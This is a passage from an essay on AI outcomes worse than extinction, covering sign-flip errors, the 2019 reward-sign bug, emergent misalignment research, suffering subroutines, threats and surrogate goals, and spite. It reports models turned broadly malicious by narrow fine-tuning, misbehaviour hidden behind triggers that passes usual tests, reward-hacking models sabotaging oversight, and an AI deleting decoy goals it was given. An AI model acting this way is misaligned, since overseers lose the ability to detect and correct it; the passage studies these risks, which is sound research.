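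The inequality measures how much two goals differ as programs, not how likely an accident is to turn one into the other. The accident would also have to leave intact the AI's ability to predict the world accurately and search well for plans. A minus sign in its predictions would only make it incompetent, and a minus sign in its planner would cancel the one in its goal, as in Mindermann and Armstrong's negated pair.

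### SignFlip and the one-in-a-million threshold

On Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes SignFlip, a near miss in which a cosmic ray makes an AI with a perfect copy of V maximise −V instead. The AI then fills every galaxy it can reach with torment. He hopes this case is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory could deal with cosmic rays. He is slightly more worried about human mistakes, because he remembers solving physics problems in college correctly except for a minus sign. Several teams could guard against such mistakes by specifying the goal independently.

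His real-life example is a typing error. In 2016 John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received a fake warning from Google about his email account. Charles Delavan, who worked on the campaign's computer systems, meant to call the message "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". Attackers got into the account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

Tomasik then asks whether giving an AI an aversion to suffering could do more harm than good. Suppose that by default the future will contain a millionth of the maximum possible suffering. An AI that opposes suffering would reduce this to zero at best, but if the sign flipped, the AI would raise it to the maximum. If the chance of a flip is p, the expected suffering is at least p times the maximum, so the aversion makes things worse on average whenever p is above one in a million.

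The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of reversal at which the aversion stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Tomasik's figures | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The aversion prevents only a tenth of the default suffering | About 1 in 10,000,000 |
| The default future contains a thousandth of the possible suffering | 1 in 1,000 |
| A reversed AI achieves only a thousandth of the possible suffering | About 1 in 1,000 |
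| Happiness counts too: the best future is worth 1, the default 0 and the worst −1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

Tomasik offers the figure of a millionth only as an illustration, and nobody has good evidence for any other figure. The fourth row matters because a reversed AI would reach the maximum only if it had a complete and correct description of what people dread and gained control of everything within reach. The last row reflects Tomasik's own point that someone who wants more of something rare, such as happiness, has much to gain if the AI works and little of it to lose if the sign flips. The comparison is worse for someone who wants less of something already rare.

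The calculation also depends on the assumption that an AI without the aversion would leave suffering at its default level. Tomasik half-jokingly recommends "positive utilitarianism", the view that only happiness matters, because a reversed version would only minimise happiness, which an empty universe would achieve. But in the previous section's example, an AI with no sign error chose the worst available future because it valued people's lives and the goods that come with hardship but ignored the badness of suffering. Removing the aversion therefore replaces the risk of a rare sign error with the risk that the AI will find some use for suffering. I strongly doubt that the second risk is smaller.

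Tomasik suspects that concern for suffering is quite positive when held by people who can do further research on such problems, but he is less sure about trying to write it explicitly into an AI's goal.

### A decoy for the reversed AI

In response, Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that an AI's design should be far from any design that would lead to a fate worse than death. He calls this principle "separation from hyperexistential risk", and he doesn't ask for the same distance from ordinary catastrophe. A calculator that correctly adds 17 and 17 is very close in design to one that answers −34, and engineers just try to prevent the error. He thinks preventing errors may also be the best anyone can do about extinction, but that designers may be able to stay far from fates worse than death because fewer designs lead to them.

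One apparent solution is to add a decoy. The AI's goal becomes U = V + W, where W makes some meaningless event the worst thing that could happen. In Yudkowsky's example, the event is someone or something writing a particular long number on a piece of paper. If the sign of U flips, the AI covers the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips. The decoy would also give anyone trying to extort the AI something harmless to threaten it with.

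However, the AI would want to get rid of W. Only W would cause these pieces of paper to be made, so the AI could prevent them by building a successor without W. Suppose, for illustration, that the worst future under V scores −1,000, a universe of decoy paper scores −10,000, and the chance of reversal is one in a million. By the AI's own standards, keeping the decoy has an expected loss of 0.01, while deleting it has an expected loss of 0.001. A reversed AI will make the paper instead of torment only if U ranks the paper below torment, and that same ranking gives the normal AI a reason to delete W.

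Yudkowsky suggests fixing this by having W refer to a harmless kind of event that would happen at least once anyway, and giving W a weight small enough that the AI makes only a little effort to prevent the event. The AI then has a reason to keep W, because a successor without W would let the event happen.

This may not be enough. Suppose ten such events would occur naturally, but a reversed AI could produce 10³⁰ of them. A one-in-a-million chance of reversal then means 10²⁴ expected events, far more than the ten that keeping W would prevent. The AI would still prefer to delete W unless the two kinds of reversed future were almost exactly equal under its goal. The decoy also fails if an error reverses only V, for instance because V comes from a separate part of the system. The AI would then maximise −V + W, so it would avoid the paper and create the torment.

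### Leaving the worst fates out of the goal

Yudkowsky's deeper solution is the limited-task AI from the previous section, which would avoid all large effects on the world except those its operators had approved. It would not need a description of the worst effects, so reversing its goal, or removing parts of the goal and reversing the rest, would not make it prefer anything worse than paperclips.

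The drawback, as one of the commenters in the previous section objected, is that the AI can't distinguish extinction from something worse. Suppose a good future is worth 1, extinction 0 and a future of torment −100. One plan has a 90% chance of the good future and a 10% chance of extinction. Another has a 91% chance of the good future and a 9% chance of torment. Their expected values are 0.9 and −8.09, but an AI that scores torment as 0 chooses the second plan. The proposal helps only if such choices are rarer or less harmful than reversals. That might be true of an AI that designs one machine for operators who compare the risks themselves, but it is much less plausible for an agent that runs a company or fights a war.

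Language models have already learned what people dread, which removes much of the proposal's original protection. −V may therefore have a short description given what a model already contains, even if the model's own goal is modest. How close such a model is to a malicious one now depends on how easily training can connect its knowledge of evil to its behaviour, which researchers have begun to measure.

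### The sign error of 2019

A sign reversal has already happened during the training of a language model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which people read a book excerpt with several possible continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and a language model then learned to write text that the reward model scored highly.

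To keep the model from writing gibberish, the training included the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model. The quantity to maximise was r − βD, where r is the reward, D measures the distance from the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty.

A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so training maximised −r − βD. This favoured the most negative text that still read like natural language. The labellers' instructions told them to treat sexually explicit content as strongly negative, so the model soon produced only such content, even from innocent openings. The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem only after the run had finished.

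Under this objective, the ideal model behaves like a Boltzmann optimiser that maximises −r with power 1/β. As an invented example, suppose the original model writes neutral text 90% of the time, cheerful text 9.9% of the time and explicit text 0.1% of the time, with rewards of 0, 1 and −1. If β is 0.1, the ideal model writes explicit text 96% of the time.

The episode supports Yudkowsky's concern that identifying something as bad can turn it into a target, because the explicit text came from an instruction meant to exclude it. It is much weaker evidence about SignFlip, because the reward model had learned only which short passages people found cheerful and inoffensive, and the language model could only write text.

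In an online discussion, *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, people argued about what the episode implied for more powerful systems. One participant had trained systems on a reversed objective many times by mistake, and they had failed to learn. This participant put the chance at under one in a million that an AI starting with no knowledge would kill everyone before anybody noticed such an error. Another participant, who had estimated around one in 3,000, lowered that estimate by a factor of ten in response to the argument. Both expected people to catch the error in time, because an AI would start out incompetent and its bad behaviour would be obvious before it had learned to deceive anyone.

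The first participant made an exception for an AI that was already very capable when it received its goal. Language models are closer to this exception than to a blank slate, since they learn about the world before their developers shape their behaviour. Still, the developers don't insert a formula for V that the model obeys literally, so there is no obvious place where a single minus sign could reverse its goal. The 2019 researchers could have caught their error sooner by letting any labeller stop the training, as they suggest in the paper, and this would be an easy precaution for larger systems too.

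### Malicious answers from narrow training

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that a model can turn broadly malicious without a sign error or any instruction to be malicious. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

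*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% on a broader set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. The model seemed to be learning about the kind of character who would secretly write such code.

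OpenAI researchers reproduced and extended the result. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Wrong answers in every subject made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers did not. For example, a model trained to give bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money. Broad misalignment also appeared in a reasoning model that received only a numerical reward for wrong answers. Because a single number carries very little information, Wang and colleagues suspect that the training activated something the model already contained.

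The bad training can also happen by accident. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned in other ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom partly reproduced this at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In OpenAI's version of the experiment, models that cheated on coding problems showed no misalignment on the main test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

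Later work has raised doubts about the exact rates. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same set of answers in several reasonable ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small model on harmless but odd material, and got rates of 5.9% with unpopular tastes in art and design and 4.5% with toilet humour. Some reported misalignment may therefore be a general effect of strange training data. Nadaf couldn't reproduce the contrast between the two presentations of insecure code in a 14-billion-parameter model. The educational version led to slightly more misaligned answers than the original.

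It is also unclear how easily developers can undo the damage. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned GPT-4o almost completely with at most a few hundred good examples, even when the examples came from a different subject. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that the apparent rapid and lasting recovery in their own experiments was largely an artefact. Their good answers were much longer than their bad ones, and once they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the recovered model again.

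A recovered model can also pass the usual tests and still misbehave in particular settings. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 25% when it was asked to format its answers as Python code. In another experiment, they trained the model on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Some models still gave misaligned answers to prompts with code-related cues even after training on 10,000 examples of good conduct.

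### Characters inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked in GPT-4o's internal activity for the source of the malicious behavior. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into many features, each corresponding to a direction in the space of possible activity. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature.

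Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o made it give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The feature also distinguished every misaligned model from every aligned one in Wang and colleagues' comparison. They propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters from its original training text, including bad ones. On this account, training it on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate the characters who would give that advice, including in their other behavior.

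Nadaf tested this explanation by extracting persona directions from a model before any harmful training. He had the model process identical responses twice, with the speaker described first as reckless and then as careful, and recorded the difference. He then blocked these directions while training the model on bad advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The result comes from one model, and blocking the directions also stopped it from learning the bad advice, so this is not yet a practical way to teach a narrow skill while preventing the broader change.

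Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and other institutions, mapped a larger set of characters in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and compared the models' internal activity. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the models' usual helpful assistant. Training seems to place a model near the assistant end of this scale but to hold it there only loosely. In one long conversation with a simulated user in distress, a model drifted away from the assistant and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the model's activity within its normal range reduced the problem.

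The far end of this scale mostly represents characters who aren't assistants. Lu and colleagues found bards, hermits, ghosts and sea monsters there, and pushing the models far in that direction often made them speak in a mystical, theatrical style. If the helpful assistant stood for V and the main direction ran from V to −V, we would expect to find a torturer at that end instead.

### How much of the goal reverses

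The experiment closest to a real reversal was done on reward models. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained a leading open reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or finance, labelling the harmful answer in each pair as the better one. For comparison, they trained another copy to prefer the more polite of two sound medical answers. The table shows how often each version then scored a harmful answer above a sound one.

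| Test | Original | Trained on politeness | Trained on harmful medical advice | Trained on harmful financial advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice in eight areas | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Eight open-ended questions | 0.5% | 0.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% |
| Making a quick buck (one of the eight) | 0% | 0% | 21% | 68% |
| Being ruler of the world (one of the eight) | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% |

The first row shows that training in one area reversed the model's preferences in seven others, but this was not a complete sign reversal. The effect weakens as the questions become less like requests for advice. On the question about ruling the world, which comes closest to asking what the future should be like, both harmful versions still usually preferred the sound answer. They also scored 85% and 90% on the safety part of a standard test, down from 96%. A model whose preferences had all been reversed would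 have got almost everything there wrong.

The preferences also became much weaker. The original model scored sound advice 37 points above harmful advice on average, so an exact reversal would have put harmful advice 37 points ahead. Its lead was only 2.6 points after the medical training and 3.6 after the financial training. Most of this shrinkage probably comes from narrow training in general, because the politeness training also reduced the gap to 3 points, without reversing it.

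Reward models matter because a reversed one could pass its preferences on to other systems, which is roughly what the 2019 bug did. Language models were harder to reverse with the same data. The corresponding language model favoured the harmful answer in 25% of pairs before this training and in 54% to 71% afterwards, depending on the method and the subject.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports another test, this one on a single value, honesty. Training on risky financial advice raised a 70-billion-parameter model's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The researchers then pushed the misaligned model's activity in a direction they had already found made the aligned model more honest. Its honesty score rose from 46% to as much as 79%, higher than before the bad training. If that training had reversed the model's concept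 of honesty, the push should have made it lie more. The model still had the same concept but had become less inclined to act on it.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, separately measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They trained eight open models on thirteen harmful datasets and scored the change in each behaviour on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. A complete reversal would bring all eight scores close to 1. The most affected model averaged 0.565, though part of that may reflect lost ability. The least affected averaged 0.001, possibly because the training method reached only some parts of its unusual architecture. One model scored 0.583 for deception but only 0.005 for flattery. Training made these models worse in some respects and barely changed them in others,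 which is hard to reconcile with a single minus sign in front of V.

### A malicious character and a maximiser of −V

These experiments make one part of Yudkowsky's concern more plausible. A trained network can contain a malicious character that a modest amount of bad data will bring out, and developers may not notice. People who expected a wrong goal to resemble a random one, such as making paperclips, should take this seriously, because the characters in a language model come from human writing and have goals that involve people, whether to help or harm them.

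But the characters are a long way from −V. Adding the toxic persona feature to GPT-4o made it talk like a comically evil villain. A villain who recommends robbing a bank presumably values money, and one who admires dictators presumably values power. Many humans want these things too, whereas an AI that maximised −V would want them only as means. It would also have good reason to give excellent advice until it was powerful enough to do more harm than bad advice could, but the models in these experiments showed their misalignment in reply to simple questions.

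An AI would also have to act on −V consistently for a long time. If each step of a hundred-step plan independently had a 20% chance of being malicious, the model would almost never carry out the whole plan. But steps in a real plan are not independent, because a model that has slipped into a character may stay in it, as the drifting conversation suggests. Most of these tests used short questions, so they provide little evidence about whether such a character would persist through a long task or make competent plans.

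The rates in these experiments therefore can't be used to estimate p in Tomasik's calculation. A model that gives malicious answers 20% of the time does not have a 20% chance of maximising −V. The evidence of partial and uneven reversal also makes an exact reversal look less likely to arise this way.

A future can be worse than extinction without an exact reversal. One participant in the discussion of the 2019 bug thought that a human mind was the closest design to a mind capable of torturing humans, since people torture each other all the time. A powerful AI that had learned to behave like a cruel ruler might want to dominate people, which would give it a reason to keep them alive. It would cause far less suffering than an AI that maximised −V, but the value of the future could still be below zero.

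## Suffering as a by-product and as a threat

An AI could cause suffering on a vast scale without being cruel or having a goal anywhere near human values. It might create suffering minds because they are useful for its work, or to put pressure on someone who cares about them. Suffering could also spread under an AI that did exactly what people wanted, if people wanted the wrong things.

### Minds that are useful to an indifferent AI

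Sotala and Gloor describe two uses an AI might have for minds that can suffer. One is labour. An AI with a large territory would probably delegate work to robots and programs, which would need some way to avoid damage and mistakes, as animals do through pain. Sotala and Gloor suggest that because pain evolved, it may be the simplest solution, and an AI that wanted efficient workers might build them to feel it. Tomasik calls such workers "suffering subroutines".

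The other use is simulation. An AI might simulate people in enough detail for them to be conscious, study how they behave, and then delete them. Bostrom calls this "mind crime". An AI might also rerun the evolution of life to estimate how often intelligence arises on other planets. DiGiovanni points out that many generations of animals could suffer in such a simulation, and that the AI might leave their suffering in to keep the results accurate.

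Workers who suffered might also enjoy their lives, which could make those lives worth living overall. Sotala and Gloor give a reason to doubt this, based on a psychological theory of what emotions are for. Negative emotions prompt a specific response, as fear prompts escape. Positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which gradually build up an individual's skills, friendships and possessions. An AI that supplied everything its workers needed would have little use for workers who built up their own resources, so it might give them negative emotions but not positive ones.

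All of this assumes that machines can suffer, which DiGiovanni describes as philosophically controversial. If they can, the amount of suffering depends on how simple a suffering program can be. If very simple algorithms suffer, an indifferent AI could run huge numbers of them in the course of pursuing other goals. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed, it would be rarer. Suffering on a large scale would also require the AI to need many such minds for a long time, and a paperclip maximiser might need few of them once it had settled on a factory design.

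### Whether suffering is the cheapest means

The evolution of pain is not strong evidence that pain is the most efficient design, because natural selection could only modify existing animals, whereas an AI could design a worker from scratch. The philosopher David Pearce has suggested minds motivated by "gradients of bliss", in which damage makes a creature feel less good instead of bad. Nobody knows whether such minds would work as well as ones that feel pain.

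The economist Robin Hanson expects digital workers copied from human brains to be generally happy, but Bostrom argues that anxious or unhappy minds could be more productive than happy ones. Sotala and Gloor reply that Hanson's forecast depends on economic pressure happening to favor well-being.

They also discuss an optimistic argument by Ben West, who thinks people who cause suffering are mostly "not evil, just lazy". People keep animals in factory farms because this is an efficient way to produce meat, and if growing meat from cells became cheaper, the same desire for efficiency would end factory farming. Machines have similarly reduced the demand for forced labour. But West grants that efficiency could also lead to suffering, for example in game worlds full of sentient characters.

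If a worker that doesn't suffer takes only slightly more energy than one that does, even a slight aversion to suffering could change which one an AI builds. Suppose a worker that suffers takes 100 units of energy and an equally good one that doesn't takes 101. A completely indifferent AI builds the first, but an AI that counts each suffering worker as a loss of 2 units builds the second. If the painless worker took 200 units, the AI would have to count the suffering as a loss of more than 100 to choose the painless one.

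An AI can cause suffering even if its goals count suffering as bad. Sotala and Gloor imagine an AI that follows classical utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering. By one of Bostrom's estimates, every second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. Taking a year to develop painless robots would lose about 3 × 10²¹ potential lives, so the AI might send robots that suffer instead.

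This route to suffering doesn't require values to be complex. The argument that human-like suffering is a tiny target among possible goals doesn't rule it out, because suffering minds could help an AI achieve a goal that doesn't mention them. Fragility matters in one version, where an AI has most human values but cares only about humans and minds sufficiently like theirs. It might then give people a wonderful future built by workers whose suffering it ignored.

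### Why an aligned AI can be a target

Someone could extort an AI that shares human values by threatening to torture people, but this wouldn't work on a paperclip maximiser, which doesn't care about them. Baumann points out in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that if an AI infers what people want, a rival may threaten it with whatever violates those preferences most effectively. Sotala and Gloor see the same problem with a proposed safety measure that would make an AI fall back on reducing suffering if its main goal failed some test. Other AIs could then create suffering to make it do what they wanted.

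The complexity of human values offers little protection against threats. A threatener doesn't need a full description of V, only one outcome that V ranks very low, and torture is easy to identify as one. Threats also don't depend on the fragility of value, since the target's values can be perfectly correct. The threatener does have to want something different from the target, so premise 3 must be true of at least one powerful agent, which could be a human.

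Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, describes Bob, who cares a great deal about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Whether he complies or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

If Bob pays, the animals are safe, so the suffering comes from threats that fail. Alice has a reason to commit in advance to carrying out her threat, because it can sway Bob only if he believes she will do it. Without that commitment, she would have little reason to follow through after he refuses, since doing so would leave her worse off and come too late to change his mind. Bob has a similar reason to commit in advance to refusing.

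DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes how two AIs could end up in this position. Each can build a successor that will always demand 60% of some resource, and each needs time to check what the other has done. Both may commit before either sees the other's commitment, and their demands then add up to 120%. They could instead promise to back down if their demands were incompatible. But each might refuse, fearing that the other would exploit this promise by demanding more.

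Even a small number of failed threats could cancel a great deal of good. Suppose a share f of all resources goes into carrying out threats, where each unit does k times as much harm as a unit does good elsewhere. The value of the future is then

(1 − f) − kf,

which falls below zero when f is more than 1/(1 + k). If harm and good are equally cheap to produce, threats would have to consume half of all resources. If harm is 99 times as cheap, 1% is enough.

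Forethought examines how good the future would be on different moral views if carrying out threats used a small but meaningful share of resources. A "mostly great" future again means one with more than half the value of the best feasible future.

| Moral view | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Subtracts bad from good, then caps the total; bad things don't weigh heavily | A mostly great future |
| The same, but bad things weigh heavily | Not mostly great |
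| Caps good and bad separately, with the cap on bad at least as large | Zero at most |
| Caps good, but bad has no cap or a much larger one | Probably below zero |
| No cap on good; bad things don't weigh heavily | Uncertain |
| No cap on good; bad things weigh heavily | Not mostly great |

Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't looked into threats in depth, and that there is little public writing on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely. They are unsure whether everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented extortion, or whether it would last. Threats could do damage even if nobody carried one out, because people with good values may be less willing to make threats and could lose most of their resources to those who do.

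### Surrogate goals

One proposed remedy is to give an AI an extra goal, so that threats target that goal instead of anything people care about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea at the Center in 2016, Baumann named it in 2017, and Yudkowsky independently considered something similar. Yudkowsky's version is the decoy described in the previous section.

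In Baumann's example, Alice wants to stay alive, and Bob might threaten to kill her unless she gives him money. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere. Alice may still pay him, just as she would have before, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere instead of killing her.

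A simpler policy would be to ignore all threats. However, this leaves threateners worse off, and Baumann worries that they would discourage others by punishing anyone who adopted it. A surrogate goal doesn't change Bob's chances of getting the money, so he has no reason to object. Surrogate goals also don't require the two sides to agree on what a fair deal would be, which DiGiovanni considers a major advantage over other ways of preventing conflict.

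Bob has to prefer the new threat, which is difficult to arrange. If making the sphere costs him more than murder, he will still threaten murder. If it costs him much less, threats become more attractive and Alice will face more of them. The right balance may change with the price of platinum, and Bob may be the only one who knows his real costs. Baumann concludes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that Alice may have to make the sphere a noticeably better target to be sure of deflecting the threat, which weakens her bargaining position.

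Bob also has to believe that Alice cares about the sphere. People usually learn what others care about by watching what they do, but a good surrogate goal should have no effect on Alice's ordinary behaviour, since otherwise she would waste time guarding against platinum spheres. Baumann hopes developers could build AIs whose goals others can inspect directly. Even then, Bob might threaten Alice with both death and the sphere to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests that Alice's dislike should grow with the size of the sphere, so Bob can raise the stakes by threatening to make a bigger one instead.

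As with Yudkowsky's decoy, the AI would have a reason to delete its surrogate goal, or to protect it with another surrogate. Baumann thinks designers could deal with this by making the AI care about keeping its modified goals, though he admits this may not be a satisfactory solution.

Surrogate goals could also encourage recklessness. An agent that expects failed negotiations to be harmless may demand more, just as insured people may take more risks. DiGiovanni expects others to accept such an arrangement only if it doesn't lead to higher demands. He also warns that developers could rule out surrogate goals by accident. For example, they might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, but the AI then couldn't adopt a surrogate goal if a war between AIs had killed everyone who could approve it.

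*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) reports the first experiments on the idea. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a user. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys an advertisement. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. They aimed to make a language model equally likely to give in to either threat.

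Explaining the idea to the model and telling it to adopt the goal worked poorly. Training the model on examples worked much better, and so did a three-step method. The model first checks for a surrogate threat, then rewrites any it finds as an ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version alone. Withholding the original matters because the model might be less likely to give in if its input showed that the threat was harmless.

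Oesterheld and colleagues also tested 1,216 situations in which the model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the model's choices by at most roughly 1–5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 for the trained models. The simple instruction changed them by more than 10 points when the model answered without reasoning first.

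These results come from older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the models could only give in or refuse. Every surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary equivalent, which real disputes may lack. The restaurant owner could answer rumours with his own advertising campaign, but it isn't clear what the matching response to burning money would be. The experiments also tested only the target of the threat, so they provide no evidence that a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it.

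Models may need help responding to threats. Oesterheld and colleagues found that even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to serious ones when they had no instructions against doing so. One such pointless threat was to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas.

### Spite

Unlike a threatener, who harms others to get something, a spiteful agent wants the harm itself. DiGiovanni thinks training could make an AI spiteful through processes like those behind malice in humans.

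Competition can reward spite when success depends on doing better than others. Suppose an AI can give up 1 point to make one rival lose 3. This hurts the AI if training selects for high scores regardless of how rivals do, but helps it if training keeps whichever of two AIs has the higher score, because it gains 2 points on its rival. The advantage shrinks as the number of rivals grows. Measured against its rivals' average score, the AI gains half a point if it has two rivals and nothing if it has three.

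A known taste for revenge can also benefit an agent in a larger group. If others expect the agent to retaliate even when doing so would harm it badly, they will avoid provoking it and may offer it better deals. Training that rewards good bargaining results could then favour AIs that really want revenge. A model might also imitate vengeful people in its training data, and DiGiovanni cites the hostile behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as an example.

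The evidence he cites for selection comes from evolutionary game theory, including work he published with Macé and Clifton in 2022. Such models can show when spite would spread, but not how often training real AI systems meets those conditions. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that the centre's experimental work in the first half of 2026 concentrated on the personas of language models, the subject of the experiments in the previous section.

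A spiteful AI would not necessarily cause suffering. It could spite a paperclip maximiser just by melting paperclips. The danger arises when its rival is humanity, or an AI that shares human values. If the spiteful AI maximises its own interests minus some multiple of its rival's, its goal contains −V, even without a sign error. This doesn't depend on V being complex or fragile, because the AI can take its rival's values as they are. The harm might stop once the rival was dead, unless the AI wanted revenge badly enough to keep victims alive or create new ones.

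### Flawed values faithfully followed

An AI that carried out people's present wishes perfectly could also spread suffering. jonleighton and david-veldran argue that aligning powerful AI with society's current values would risk amplifying "our present moral blind spots" and making them permanent. They say such an AI, once beyond human control, might expand factory farming, spread wild animals to new places, create digital minds that suffer, or pursue other measures of success while neglecting suffering.

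Farming shows how much suffering ordinary preferences can cause without malice. People killed at least 10 billion land animals for food in 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020, according to DiGiovanni. A review from the Center for Reducing Suffering found that AI governance systematically leaves out animals' interests. The rare mentions of animals usually treat them as a resource or as part of an ecosystem.

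People might correct these attitudes in time. DiGiovanni notes that moral concern has historically expanded, and that cultivated meat may remove the demand for farmed animals. But cultivated meat would not help wild animals, and some people value untouched nature for its own sake. If their descendants seeded other planets with life and left it alone, the suffering of Earth's evolutionary history could recur on each planet.

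Forethought gives a reason to doubt that moral progress will continue by itself. Many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and arguing for themselves. Chickens can't do this, and developers could design digital minds that never complain. An AI might also lock in present values before anyone has time to improve them.

Future suffering could come from deliberate cruelty as well as neglect. Many people believe that criminals deserve to suffer, and Sotala and Gloor suggest that advanced technology could keep prisoners alive for endless punishment. They also consider an AI that gives every living person a planet or galaxy to run without rules. With 20 billion reachable galaxies and 8 billion people, each person would get two or three. If one person in a million were a sadist, sadists would control about 20,000 galaxies. That would be an s-risk, although happiness in the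 other galaxies could outweigh the suffering.

Whether such an AI counts as misaligned depends on what "human values" means. If V is what people would prefer after reflection, and reflection would lead them to care about animals and digital minds, then an AI that follows their present wishes has the wrong goal, and premise 3 is true. If V is what people want now, the AI is aligned and the harm occurs anyway. In either case, the harm doesn't require human values to be complex. The problem resembles the missing aversion in the section on near misses, except that here the people giving the instructions lack the aversion themselves.

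A small group with better values might still improve matters through trade. Forethought suggests that if most people cared little about digital minds and could treat them well at low cost, a minority who cared could pay them to do so. But anyone known to be willing to pay gives others a reason to threaten worse treatment, so the benefits of trade depend partly on whether people can prevent extortion.

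## Comparing these outcomes with extinction

Whether an outcome is worse than extinction depends on what would exist after humans died out, and the universe might not be empty. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that AIs replacing people need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the AIs were intelligent and sentient and had good lives. Even AIs that felt nothing might create large numbers of other beings with good lives, though they might also create beings with bad ones. Althaus and Gloor, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, note that futures without humans could differ tremendously in how much suffering they contain.

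### What extinction would leave behind

Suppose one AI would kill everyone and build a civilisation with a value of −5, while another would keep people alive in a future with a value of −3. The second future has negative value but is better than the extinction the first AI would cause. If the first AI's civilisation instead had a value of 40, a fairly pleasant human future with a value of 10 would be worse than extinction followed by that civilisation.

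Aliens could also colonise space if humans do not. Tomasik considers a case in which colonisation guided by human values would cause 0.5 units of suffering and colonisation by aliens would cause 1 unit. If suffering is all that matters, humans should colonise space only if the chance that aliens would otherwise do so is above 50%. If there is a 50% chance that human values would stop guiding the process, and the result would then be as bad as alien colonisation, the threshold rises to 75%. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident that aliens would colonise space.

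Greaves avoids choosing a zero point by measuring the value of humanity's future as how much would be lost if humanity died out immediately and painlessly. Setting an empty universe at zero is therefore only a convenience, but anyone who calls an outcome worse than extinction still has to say which kind of extinction they mean.

People also disagree about whether it is a loss if people who would have had good lives are never born. On the total view, the value of a future is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, so early extinction would be an enormous loss. Greaves says the implications of "person-affecting" views are less clear. Roughly, these views judge outcomes by how they affect particular people, and an empty universe has nobody in it to miss out. Extinction would still kill eight billion people, which almost everyone considers terrible. A few writers think early extinction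 would be good on balance because of the harm humans do to other species.

### How moral views rank four universes

The table ranks four possible futures from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), with equals signs for ties, leaving aside the deaths of people alive today. The first future is empty. In the second, 100 beings enjoy a single pleasant experience repeated forever. The third is mixed, with 90 happy beings, who have friendships and make discoveries, and 30 who suffer severely. The fourth has 100 beings in torment. Each happy life counts as +1 and each miserable one as −1, and each being could stand for a trillion.

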